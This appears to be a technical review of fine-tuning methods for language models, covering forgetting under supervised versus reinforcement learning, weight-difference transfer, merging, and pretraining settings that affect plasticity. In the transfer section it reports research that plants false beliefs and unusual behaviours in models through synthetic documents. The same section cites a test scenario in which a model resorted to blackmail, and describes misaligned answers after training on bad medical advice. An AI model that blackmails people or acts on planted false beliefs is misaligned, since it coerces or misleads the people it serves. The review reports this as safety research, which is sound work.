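A practical advantage of adapters is that their strength can be adjusted after training. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on about 17,000 Portuguese oil-drilling reports, then multiplied the adapters' correction by factors from 0.1 to 1. They scored each model by how closely its answers resembled the reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% with the adapter at full strength and 71.9% at the best partial strength,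 while Llama-3.1-8B went from 63.2% to 68.5%. They picked the best strength using the same test questions as the reported scores, which biases the best score upward, but the adjustment takes almost no effort to try.

### Why some methods forget more

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, using both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They ran each method with many settings to compare models that were equally good at the new task. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly moved after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the model was trained on maths.

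To explain the gap, they looked for something that predicted forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π_0 and the fine-tuned model π:

KL(π_0 ‖ π) = Σ_y π_0(y | x) log( π_0(y | x) / π(y | x) )

averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model abandons responses the original would have given. A developer can estimate it during training without any data from older tasks.

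The clearest evidence comes from a toy experiment in which a small network learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. KL divergence on the digits predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. For measures of how far the weights had moved, R² was only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71, which is the relevant figure for anyone adapting a language model, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 0.96.

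Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution with low KL because it starts from what the model already does. Imagine a question with two acceptable answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 40% and 10%. The other half goes to wrong answers. Rewarding both acceptable answers equally leads, in the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, to 80% and 20%, the same proportions as before. A supervised dataset that always uses the second answer leads to 0% and 100%. Measured from the new model to the original, the divergence is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. (Their proof uses this direction of KL, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy experiment, with an R² of 0.93.)

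Supervised fine-tuning can limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does if it uses the right examples. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct digit labels would change the network least, and training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This calculation is rarely possible for real tasks.

Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained finished models on one task and measured the average change in scores on others, including mathematics and safety. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct responses from a larger Llama model. The table shows percentage points, and a negative loss means the score improved.

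| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
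| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Lowering the learning rate during supervised fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but the models scored lower on the new task than at a higher rate, even after more passes through the data.

GRPO limits forgetting mainly because it trains on responses from the current model, known as on-policy data. It often also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning on correct responses generated once, before training, caused severe forgetting. When the team generated new responses at the start of every pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. This is a useful compromise for a developer who can check answers but doesn't have the resources for full reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes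 a 2026 method by Shenfeld and others that needs no reward. The student model writes responses, and a teacher model that has seen a demonstration supervises them.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by treating a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. If the training examples show only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour zero probability. If a fraction of the examples show the old behaviour, the best fit gives it that fraction of the probability, which is why replay data helps. In the same analysis, reinforcement learning largely preserves the old behaviour, but part of this advantage comes from assuming that the training target already includes that behaviour.

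### Objections to the KL explanation

The link between KL and forgetting may not be general. Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton report that it did not always hold in their runs.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, arguing that KL on the new task predicts forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar. For example, a model's answers about navigation may barely change while its answers about medical images change a great deal. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation and financial charts, using recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the starting model. Standard reinforcement learning still greatly reduced performance on the earlier tasks.

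This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, which mostly tested abilities from the model's original training. Skills learned a few thousand examples ago may be more fragile. But a company planning to add one skill after another can't rely on reinforcement learning to keep the earlier ones intact.

Forgetting can also happen within a single task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and used them as supervised data for two fresh copies of the model, one trained in the original order and the other in random order. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the original-order copy finished at 53.2% and the shuffled copy at 57.0%. By the end of training, the original-order copy had fallen 12.4 points from its best success rate on each problem, and the shuffled copy 4.3. A likely reason for the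 forgetting is that in reinforcement learning, a problem the model always solves stops producing a training signal, while training on other problems continues to change the weights. Mixing earlier successes back into reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting.

### Thomson Reuters drops the supervised stage

Supervised fine-tuning often comes before reinforcement learning, but Chen and colleagues did not use it as a separate stage. In their trials it quickly reduced the model's general ability, even with a broad dataset that included replay data, and DPO did much less damage. They still included some demonstrations in the continued pretraining mix and trained on others through the supervised term in the DPO loss.

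*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) supports that decision with tests on seven finished models of up to 80 billion parameters. Most of the team works at Thomson Reuters, so this is not independent confirmation. Supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, a mix of general and either legal or medical material, caused the largest decline in general behaviour. DPO on 126,000 pairs caused a smaller decline, and using it after supervised fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. A developer can easily miss the damage. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters improved slightly on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, while a measure of its multilingual ability fell by 16.4%.

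These results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which found that SimPO, another preference method that uses fixed data, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. But SimPO has no frozen reference model, and Thomson Reuters often used its own model's responses as the rejected ones. Either difference could explain why DPO had a milder effect, although nobody has tested them separately. The first DPO stage still lowered Thomson's coding score by 2.9% and its writing score by 3.3%, while raising its multilingual score by 9.1% and its reasoning score by 5.1%.

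The evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that they do after fine-tuning on school maths, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size.

### What each method can add, and how much data it takes

| Method | Best suited to adding | Amounts used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Knowledge of a field or language | 10 billion tokens for Portuguese, 200 billion at Thomson Reuters |
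| Supervised fine-tuning | Format, tone, and skills that examples can demonstrate | Baseten used up to 30,000 examples, Thede and colleagues 60,000 |
| DPO | Behaviour, where the model can already produce both the better and the worse response | Thede and colleagues used 126,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Skills with checkable results, at which the model sometimes succeeds | Luo and colleagues used 1,400 to 8,000 items per task, Thinking Machines about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each |

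The table lists the amounts teams chose, and smaller amounts might have worked. A change of format probably needs far fewer examples than the table lists, because every example teaches the same thing.

Adding knowledge is different because new facts have to come from outside the model. At one bit per attempt, the 320,000 attempts in Thinking Machines' maths run carry at most 40 kilobytes of outside information, about as much as a short story in plain text. That can be enough to make a model use its existing knowledge much more reliably, but it's too little to teach the model a legal code.

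## Starting from a base model or from a finished one

A base model has no assistant skills to lose when it is trained on billions of tokens of raw text. Turning the result into a usable assistant then requires demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. Most organisations that adapt a model have far less data and experience for those stages than its original developer.

A finished model already has that work done, but continued pretraining gradually undoes it. Ordinary documents contain few examples of answering a user, calling a tool or declining a request, so training on next-token loss does little to preserve those habits. In the Wolof experiments, for example, adding continued pretraining before fine-tuning made the finished Qwen model lose more of its coding ability than fine-tuning alone did.

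The choice therefore depends on whether the post-training a developer can do is better than what would remain of the original post-training after further training. If the maker published both the base and finished checkpoints, the developer may be able to use both.

### Comparing the two starting points

In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared T5, an older Google model, with Flan-T5, the same model after instruction tuning. They trained both on legal and general instructions at four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and tested them on 162 legal tasks. Flan-T5 was the better starting point at the three larger sizes, but at the smallest size the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

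The standard run covered only 128,000 examples, so T5 had little training in which to catch up with Flan-T5. The training data also consisted of instructions, so Flan-T5 continued training on a format it had already learned. The result is good evidence about supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't show what happens when a finished model is trained on raw text.

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) did train Llama 2 13B on raw text, using 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then fine-tuned it on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses. GPT-4 gave the answers to 80 questions a grade out of 10.

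| Route | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 |
| Finished model, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 |
| Base model, continued pretraining, Meta's post-training added back | 7.03 |
| Base model, continued pretraining, fine-tuning, Meta's post-training added back | 7.37 |

The finished model was a slightly better start than the base model, but both routes that used the two checkpoints together did better still.

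### Adding two updates together

Adding post-training back takes only subtraction and addition. Let D be the change that the original developer made in post-training, and U the change that someone else makes by training the base model further:

D = θ_finished − θ_base

U = θ_trained − θ_base

Huang and colleagues call D the chat vector and add it to the trained base model:

θ_new = θ_trained + D

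Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, start from the other end. They also train the base model, but then apply its update to the finished one:

θ_new = θ_finished + U

These formulas give the same weights, since both equal θ_base + U + D. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the finished model and 0.46 after continued pretraining. Then D is 0.03, U is −0.04, and both formulas give 0.49. The second formula suits LoRA, because a developer can attach U to the finished model as an adapter.

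It isn't obvious that this should work, because neither update took account of the other. One reason it can is that post-training changes the weights very little. According to Wu and colleagues, the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2% on average. When changes are small enough, a model's output f responds to them roughly in proportion, so their effects add:

f(θ_base + U + D) ≈ f(θ_base) + g·U + g·D

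Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The approximation leaves out the interaction between U and D. If the two updates change the same parts of the network in conflicting ways, that interaction can be large, and the combined model may do neither job well. The algebra doesn't rule this out, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference in weights between the finished and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With no further training, the model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 46.9% and passed that of Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B.

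Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, give each update its own strength:

θ_new = θ_base + aU + bD

They trained on news articles from 2020, usually set both a and b to 0.5, and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in each response. On questions about the news, the finished Llama 3 8B scored 33, direct training raised the score to 38, and RE-Adapt raised it to 46. On unrelated questions, the finished model scored 46, direct training lowered the score to 39, and RE-Adapt raised it to 52. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern with smaller differences. With Gemma 7B, RE-Adapt gained almost nothing over direct training.

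The news articles probably didn't cause the improvement on unrelated questions. Llama 3's score on those questions also rose when Fleshman and Van Durme weakened its post-training without adding new data. Part of RE-Adapt's advantage therefore comes from setting b below 1. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, found a similar effect across several model families on tasks where the prompt includes a few worked examples. Weakening the post-training also made the models worse at following instructions, which RE-Adapt's question-answering tests would largely not measure.

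### Raw text on the finished model or on the base

Guerra and colleagues trained the oil-drilling adapters described earlier on base models, then attached them to finished ones. They also trained adapters directly on the finished models with the same reports. The transferred adapters did better at all five checkpoints for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At full strength, the directly trained adapters left both models worse than with no adapter.

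Ordinary fine-tuning of the finished models on question-and-answer examples still worked better than transferring adapters trained on raw text. It gave scores of about 75.6%, compared with 71.9% and 68.5% for the best transferred adapters. Combining the two kinds of adapter raised Llama's score to 76.0% but did not improve Qwen's. A high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is factually right.

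The most thorough test so far is *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues. They wanted to give models specific false beliefs or unusual behaviours for safety research, using synthetic documents that treat the belief as true. This is a convenient way to study continued pretraining because the model can't have learned the material beforehand. They trained one LoRA adapter on the finished model and another on the base model, then added the base model's adapter to the finished model.

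The table shows their results for five false claims taught to Qwen3-14B. Capability is the average score on tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use. Separation is how many percentage points more likely the model is to call real things real than to call invented things real.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Capability | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original finished model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
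| Trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Trained directly, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Update trained on the base, then transferred | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

The third row matters most because it compares two models that learned about the same amount. A model that learned less from a transferred update would naturally be damaged less. In this row, direct training lowered capability by 12.6 points, while transfer lowered it by less than one point.

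Other experiments in the paper are less favourable to transfer. When Nutter and colleagues taught Llama-3.3-70B four unusual behaviours, direct training and transfer both reduced its capability by about 6 points. The behaviours were also much weaker after transfer, with an average score of 42.5, compared with 74.6 after direct training and 27.2 for the original model. Transfer still preserved the distinction between real and invented things far better. It also did better on that measure in a single run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and there the two methods instilled the behaviour about equally well.

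Transfer is a shortcut for training the base model and then repeating post-training, so Nutter and colleagues also ran the full procedure. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the documents mixed with general text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. This model scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A transferred update gave 65%, well below the full procedure but far above the 3% from training the already post-trained model directly. Their post-training was tiny by commercial standards, so the gap might be different for a model with months of post-training.

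The shortcut can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. Other researchers had given NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super documents about how it should behave, partway through training. After supervised fine-tuning, that model still resorted to blackmail in 31.5% of runs of a test scenario, compared with 37% for a version that had not seen the documents. When Nutter and colleagues transferred the same update to the fine-tuned version, the rate was 1.2%. Later training had removed most of the effect from the first model, but the transferred update never went through that training. Someone using transfer to preview a full training run should expect the full run to have a smaller effect.

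### Where the arithmetic fails

Subtraction requires two models of the same shape. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often add tokens to its vocabulary, which changes the size of the matrices that convert tokens to and from numbers. For one Mistral-based model with a different vocabulary, Huang and colleagues had to use a workaround: they left those matrices out and applied D at half strength, which worked.

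Adding back the original post-training can also restore unwanted behavior. Meta's post-training for Llama 2 was mostly in English, and when Huang and colleagues added D, the weight change from that post-training, to a separate Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of the answers to a set of safety questions were in Chinese. Halving D fixed the language but reduced the general score from 7.07 to 4.61. Fine-tuning in Chinese first and then adding half of D solved both problems, but required the supervised stage that the method was supposed to replace.

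Transfer can fail on a strong finished model too. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 2,000 maths problems and averaged their accuracy over five tests. Direct training lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 16.8% to 8.9%, while Shadow-FT raised it to 18.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 41.3% and got worse with both methods, falling to 21.2% with direct training and 38.0% with Shadow-FT. All methods used the same learning rate, so a lower one might have reduced the losses from direct training. Qwen's maker had already trained it heavily on mathematics, so it probably learned little from 2,000 worked solutions beyond a different way of writing them out.

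Ruan and colleagues deal with this by consulting the finished model while training the base. For each token in the training data they record q_t, the probability that the finished model gives it, and minimise

L = −Σ q_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability from the base model in training. A token that the finished model finds unlikely counts for little, so the update learns less that conflicts with the model it will join. Qwen's average rose to 42.9%. Using the base model's own probabilities as the weights gave only 41.0%, so the finished model's guidance was doing something useful. Accuracy on medical questions also improved, from 62.6% to 68.8% for Llama. But a fact that is new to the finished model will often be a token it finds unlikely, and this method tells the base model to pay less attention to exactly those tokens. That makes it a doubtful choice for teaching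 unfamiliar material.

Finally, the right strength for an update varies widely. Guerra and colleagues got their best results by adding only 0.3 or 0.4 of U. Nutter and colleagues used full strength for documents but found that conversations behaved differently. Fine-tuning a finished Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice made it give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions. The transferred update produced such answers to only 0.13% of questions at full strength, but 15.8% at three times full strength. A developer who tests only at full strength, the default, could wrongly conclude that transfer doesn't work or that a dataset is harmless.

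### Merging, and the Thomson Reuters sweep

Merging needs no base model. It averages the weights from before and after training:

θ = (1 − α)θ_start + αθ_trained

Setting α = 1 keeps the trained model, and α = 0 keeps the starting one. The formula is equivalent to θ_start + α(θ_trained − θ_start), so merging keeps a fraction α of the change made by training. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and α is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.53.

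Thomson Reuters, which started from a finished Qwen model, used merging to recover the skills that continued pretraining had eroded. Chen and colleagues tested how hard to train and how much of the change to keep, using peak learning rates of 2×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁶, 1×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁵ and budgets of 20, 40, 100 and 200 billion tokens. They merged each resulting checkpoint with the one from just before continued pretraining, giving the newer checkpoint a weight (α) from 0.1 to 1, and gave every version the same amount of post-training.

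To compare the runs, they multiplied the learning rate by the number of tokens and called the product training strength. The highest value among the runs is 100 times the lowest. The measure is rough because 20 billion tokens at the highest rate give the same value as 200 billion at the lowest, even though the second model was trained on ten times as much text.

Strong training followed by a cautious merge that kept less of the change from training consistently beat gentler training, both on legal and other specialist tasks and on general ability. The best available trade-offs between specialist and general ability all came from strongly trained, merged checkpoints.

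This is surprising because a cautious merge and a gentle run both end close to the starting weights, though they can end in different places. A gentle run stops early, when the model may have learned the style of legal writing and little else, while a merge moves the weights slightly towards those of a model that has finished learning the material. This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

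The sweep's results are standardised scores, which show that one setting beat another but not by how many points on any real test. Even so, a developer with only a finished model shouldn't assume that the gentlest training run is the safest.

The best ratio depends on what the model already knows. *Soro* (2026), which adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Tajik, found that about 80% adapted weights and 20% original finished weights worked best at both sizes tested. Gemma probably knew far less Tajik than Qwen knew law, so the developers had more reason to keep what the new training had taught. Merging takes so little compute that trying ten ratios requires little more than running the tests ten times, unless the developer also post-trains each version, as Thomson Reuters did.

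### Which checkpoints developers release

These methods depend on what the original developer published. Ant Group's Ling 3.0 release includes two models, each at three stages of training. Olmo 3 includes intermediate checkpoints, as does Prelude, from the European project OpenEuroLLM. Marin's Snowball is a fully open base model.

The last checkpoint before post-training appears to be the most useful one for transferring an update. Nutter and colleagues used the public Olmo 3 32B checkpoints to train the same adapter at four points: after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation, and on the final Instruct model. They then attached each adapter to the final model. The adapter trained before post-training reduced the separation between real and invented things only from 72.1 to 69.5 points, while the other three reduced it to between 41.8 and 48.7. Training on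 the supervised or preference-optimised checkpoint instead of the final model did not help, so outsiders cannot use this method well if a developer publishes a supervised checkpoint but no base model.

The early adapter also worked on every later checkpoint the team tried, including those from the separate reasoning branch of Olmo 3. A company whose model gets a new post-training release every few months could therefore reuse one adapter instead of retraining it each time, provided that the base stays the same. However, the trained behaviour was again weaker, scoring 42.4 on the final Instruct model against 57.0 for direct training.

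Some developers publish only the finished model, as Moonshot appears to have done with Kimi K2.5. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 over safety concerns. Withholding a base model keeps a version without safety tuning out of circulation, but it also rules out every method that needs D or U.

### Training when only the finished model is available

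*IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) proposes turning raw text into the instruction-and-response format that a finished model already uses. A program parses each sentence of a document and writes an instruction and a response from it. In some exercises, the model restores a hidden token or phrase. In others, it lists the relations in a sentence as subject, verb and object, or rebuilds the sentence from such a list. This trains the model to answer requests while it learns the text, and nobody has to write examples by hand.

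They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using news articles and scientific papers, then asked questions about the documents and scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. The benefit was clearest in full fine-tuning of Llama on news. Plain next-token training reduced the model's score from 34.7 to 0.2, while the three kinds of exercise raised it to between 35.5 and 36.8.

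The exercises beat next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five losses were among the six comparisons that used Llama with LoRA, where next-token training was already safe. So the exercises may work mainly by preventing damage, in which case a developer who has already limited the damage with LoRA has less to gain from them. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once, on small models, and most of the gains were only a point or two.

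The other option is merging, which needs only the finished model and the newly trained one. A team could use both options by training hard on instruction-style text and then keeping a fraction of the change. Thomson Reuters came fairly close to this by including documents rewritten as questions and answers in its training mix, but it didn't test how much of the benefit came from the format.

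## How pretraining choices affect later training

It is usually sensible to choose the base model that predicts text better. Models with lower pretraining loss tend to do better after fine-tuning, and Cursor found that lower loss also predicted better results from reinforcement learning. But there are exceptions, which matter to people adapting a model because developers mostly choose pretraining settings to make the base model's loss as low as possible.

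An adapted model can perform worse than expected because it learned the new task poorly or because it lost too much of its earlier capabilities. A pretraining choice can affect one of these problems without affecting the other.

### More pretraining, worse fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model with public checkpoints from its whole 3-trillion-token pretraining run. They fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaging the results of three runs.

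Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss was only 2 or 3%. The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens. When they trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image score but lowered some of the text scores.

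A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it was not trained for long enough relative to its size. The smaller model's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to match that. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, overtraining is mainly a risk for small models with very long pretraining. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, while Arcee AI's 400-billion-parameter model was trained on about 43 per parameter.

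### Adding noise to the weights

Checkpoints from a single run differ in their learning rate as well as in how much text they have seen. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Then they added random noise to the weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

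Here θ is the trained weights and γ sets the strength of the noise. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the weights at the start of training, so the noise is proportional to each weight's initial scale. Because the noise contains no training signal, the rise in perplexity on ordinary web text shows how fragile the weights are.

The same noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. In an invented example, three models have perplexities of 30, 27 and 26, in order of training length, and the noise adds 1, 2 and 4, giving 31, 29 and 30. At first, longer pretraining lowers the base model's perplexity by more than it increases the damage from noise. Later, the damage grows by more than the base perplexity falls, so the noisy models' perplexity follows a U-shaped curve. Stronger noise makes this rise begin earlier in pretraining.

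Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in some cases, because a fragile model can be trained at a lower rate, but that rate may be too low for it to learn the task. Even then, longer pretraining worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and perplexity on the new task for two.

A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but the noise can then disturb that feature too, which raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of dimensions. If the strength falls from 1 to 0.1, the decrease in loss shrinks a hundredfold and the increase only tenfold, so eventually learning a new feature raises the loss more than it lowers it. Language models aren't linear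 networks, so this shows only that the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to language.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) adds some independent support. It tested whether small disturbances during fine-tuning lead a model to a different solution, and found that longer pretraining can make OLMo checkpoints less stable when they train on school maths. However, *EvoLM* (2025) cites earlier research in which heavily trained models improved reliably, though mostly in tests done before any post-training.

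### Learning-rate decay as a cause

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of catastrophic overtraining to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Their argument depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. A small change to the weights does much more harm in a sharp region than in a flat one.

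The learning rate limits how sharp a region the weights can settle in. Take a single weight at distance x from its best value, with a loss of ½κx², where κ is the curvature. The gradient is κx, so a step at learning rate η moves the weight to

x_new = (1 − ηκ)x

If κ is larger than 2/η, the bracket is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than the last. The weight can't settle where the curvature is above 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or above 200 at a rate of 0.01. Lowering the rate therefore lets a model settle into narrower valleys, where its loss is lower but small changes to its weights raise the loss more. These limits are exact only for plain gradient descent on a simple loss, and language models train with more complicated optimisers.

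The best evidence comes from Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. Both should have risen throughout the run if the amount of text were the only cause.

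Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Developers also tend to change the data mix when they lower the learning rate, which could contribute. Learning-rate decay doesn't obviously explain the results for the small controlled models, which all finished at a rate of zero and still became more sensitive when trained on more text. But a longer schedule includes more steps at low rates, so both explanations could be partly right.

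A more direct test changes only the learning rate schedule. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with a constant learning rate and with several kinds of decay. They then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data, searching for its best fine-tuning rate. The table compares the constant-rate model with the best decayed model on each measure. A positive loss difference means the constant-rate model predicted text less well.

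| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with midtraining | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with midtraining | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with midtraining | +0.055 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, but they appear in all six rows, and in each case the model that looked worse before fine-tuning was better afterward. The decayed 1-billion-parameter models were also two to three times as sharp. These results show that learning-rate decay makes fine-tuning less effective, at least at these sizes, but they don't show that sharpness is the whole reason.

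### Pretraining for flatter weights

If sharp weights are the problem, a developer could try to avoid them from the outset. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, begin with an approximation for how much fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss L:

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ

Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, ‖Δ‖ is its size, and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. According to the formula, doubling the size of the change quadruples the damage, and halving the curvature halves it. Whoever fine-tunes the model has most control over the size of the change, while the original developer has most control over the curvature. In the paper's tests, the formula usually overestimated the damage, and did so by more for models with longer pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

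Their main method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, the training program first moves the weights a short way to a point with higher loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also have low loss. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

They pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions and music. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with the standard optimiser and 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, when both versions reached the same loss on the code. SAM also reduced forgetting when they compared models with the same pretraining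 loss, which suggests that it wasn't just acting like a shorter pretraining run, even though it often produced a worse base model.

Raising the peak learning rate or shortening the decay phase takes less compute and also reduced forgetting, even when it made the base model worse. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest phase tested, gave the best results after fine-tuning.

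Watts and colleagues then midtrained OLMo-2-1B, which already had 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, on another 50 billion. Its average benchmark score was 43.2 with the usual optimiser and 42.9 with SAM. Fine-tuning reversed the order. The SAM version lost 31% less of its score after training on one maths dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions, but it had no advantage after training on music. It also lost 40% less when they compressed its weights to 4 bits each, which many people do to run a model on cheaper hardware. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, preference optimisation or LoRA.

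### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. After the usual gradient update, which gives θ′, the training program also subtracts a small fraction of the old weights:

θ_{t+1} = θ′_t − ηλθ_t

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Many developers set λ to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values and fine-tuned each one on six reasoning tasks. The table gives the value of λ that worked best by each measure.

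| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the most relevant, because the small models people download have usually had long pretraining. In that row, the default of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0, which is about 10% higher perplexity than the default. Both higher settings still did noticeably better than the default after fine-tuning.

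The best weight decay value also fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as pretraining got longer. Many current small models are trained on far more than 140 tokens per parameter, so the advantage of strong weight decay might shrink further in them. Han and colleagues say that a much lower pretraining loss could matter more than plasticity in very large or heavily trained models. Their summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), leaves open the question of the effect in much larger models.

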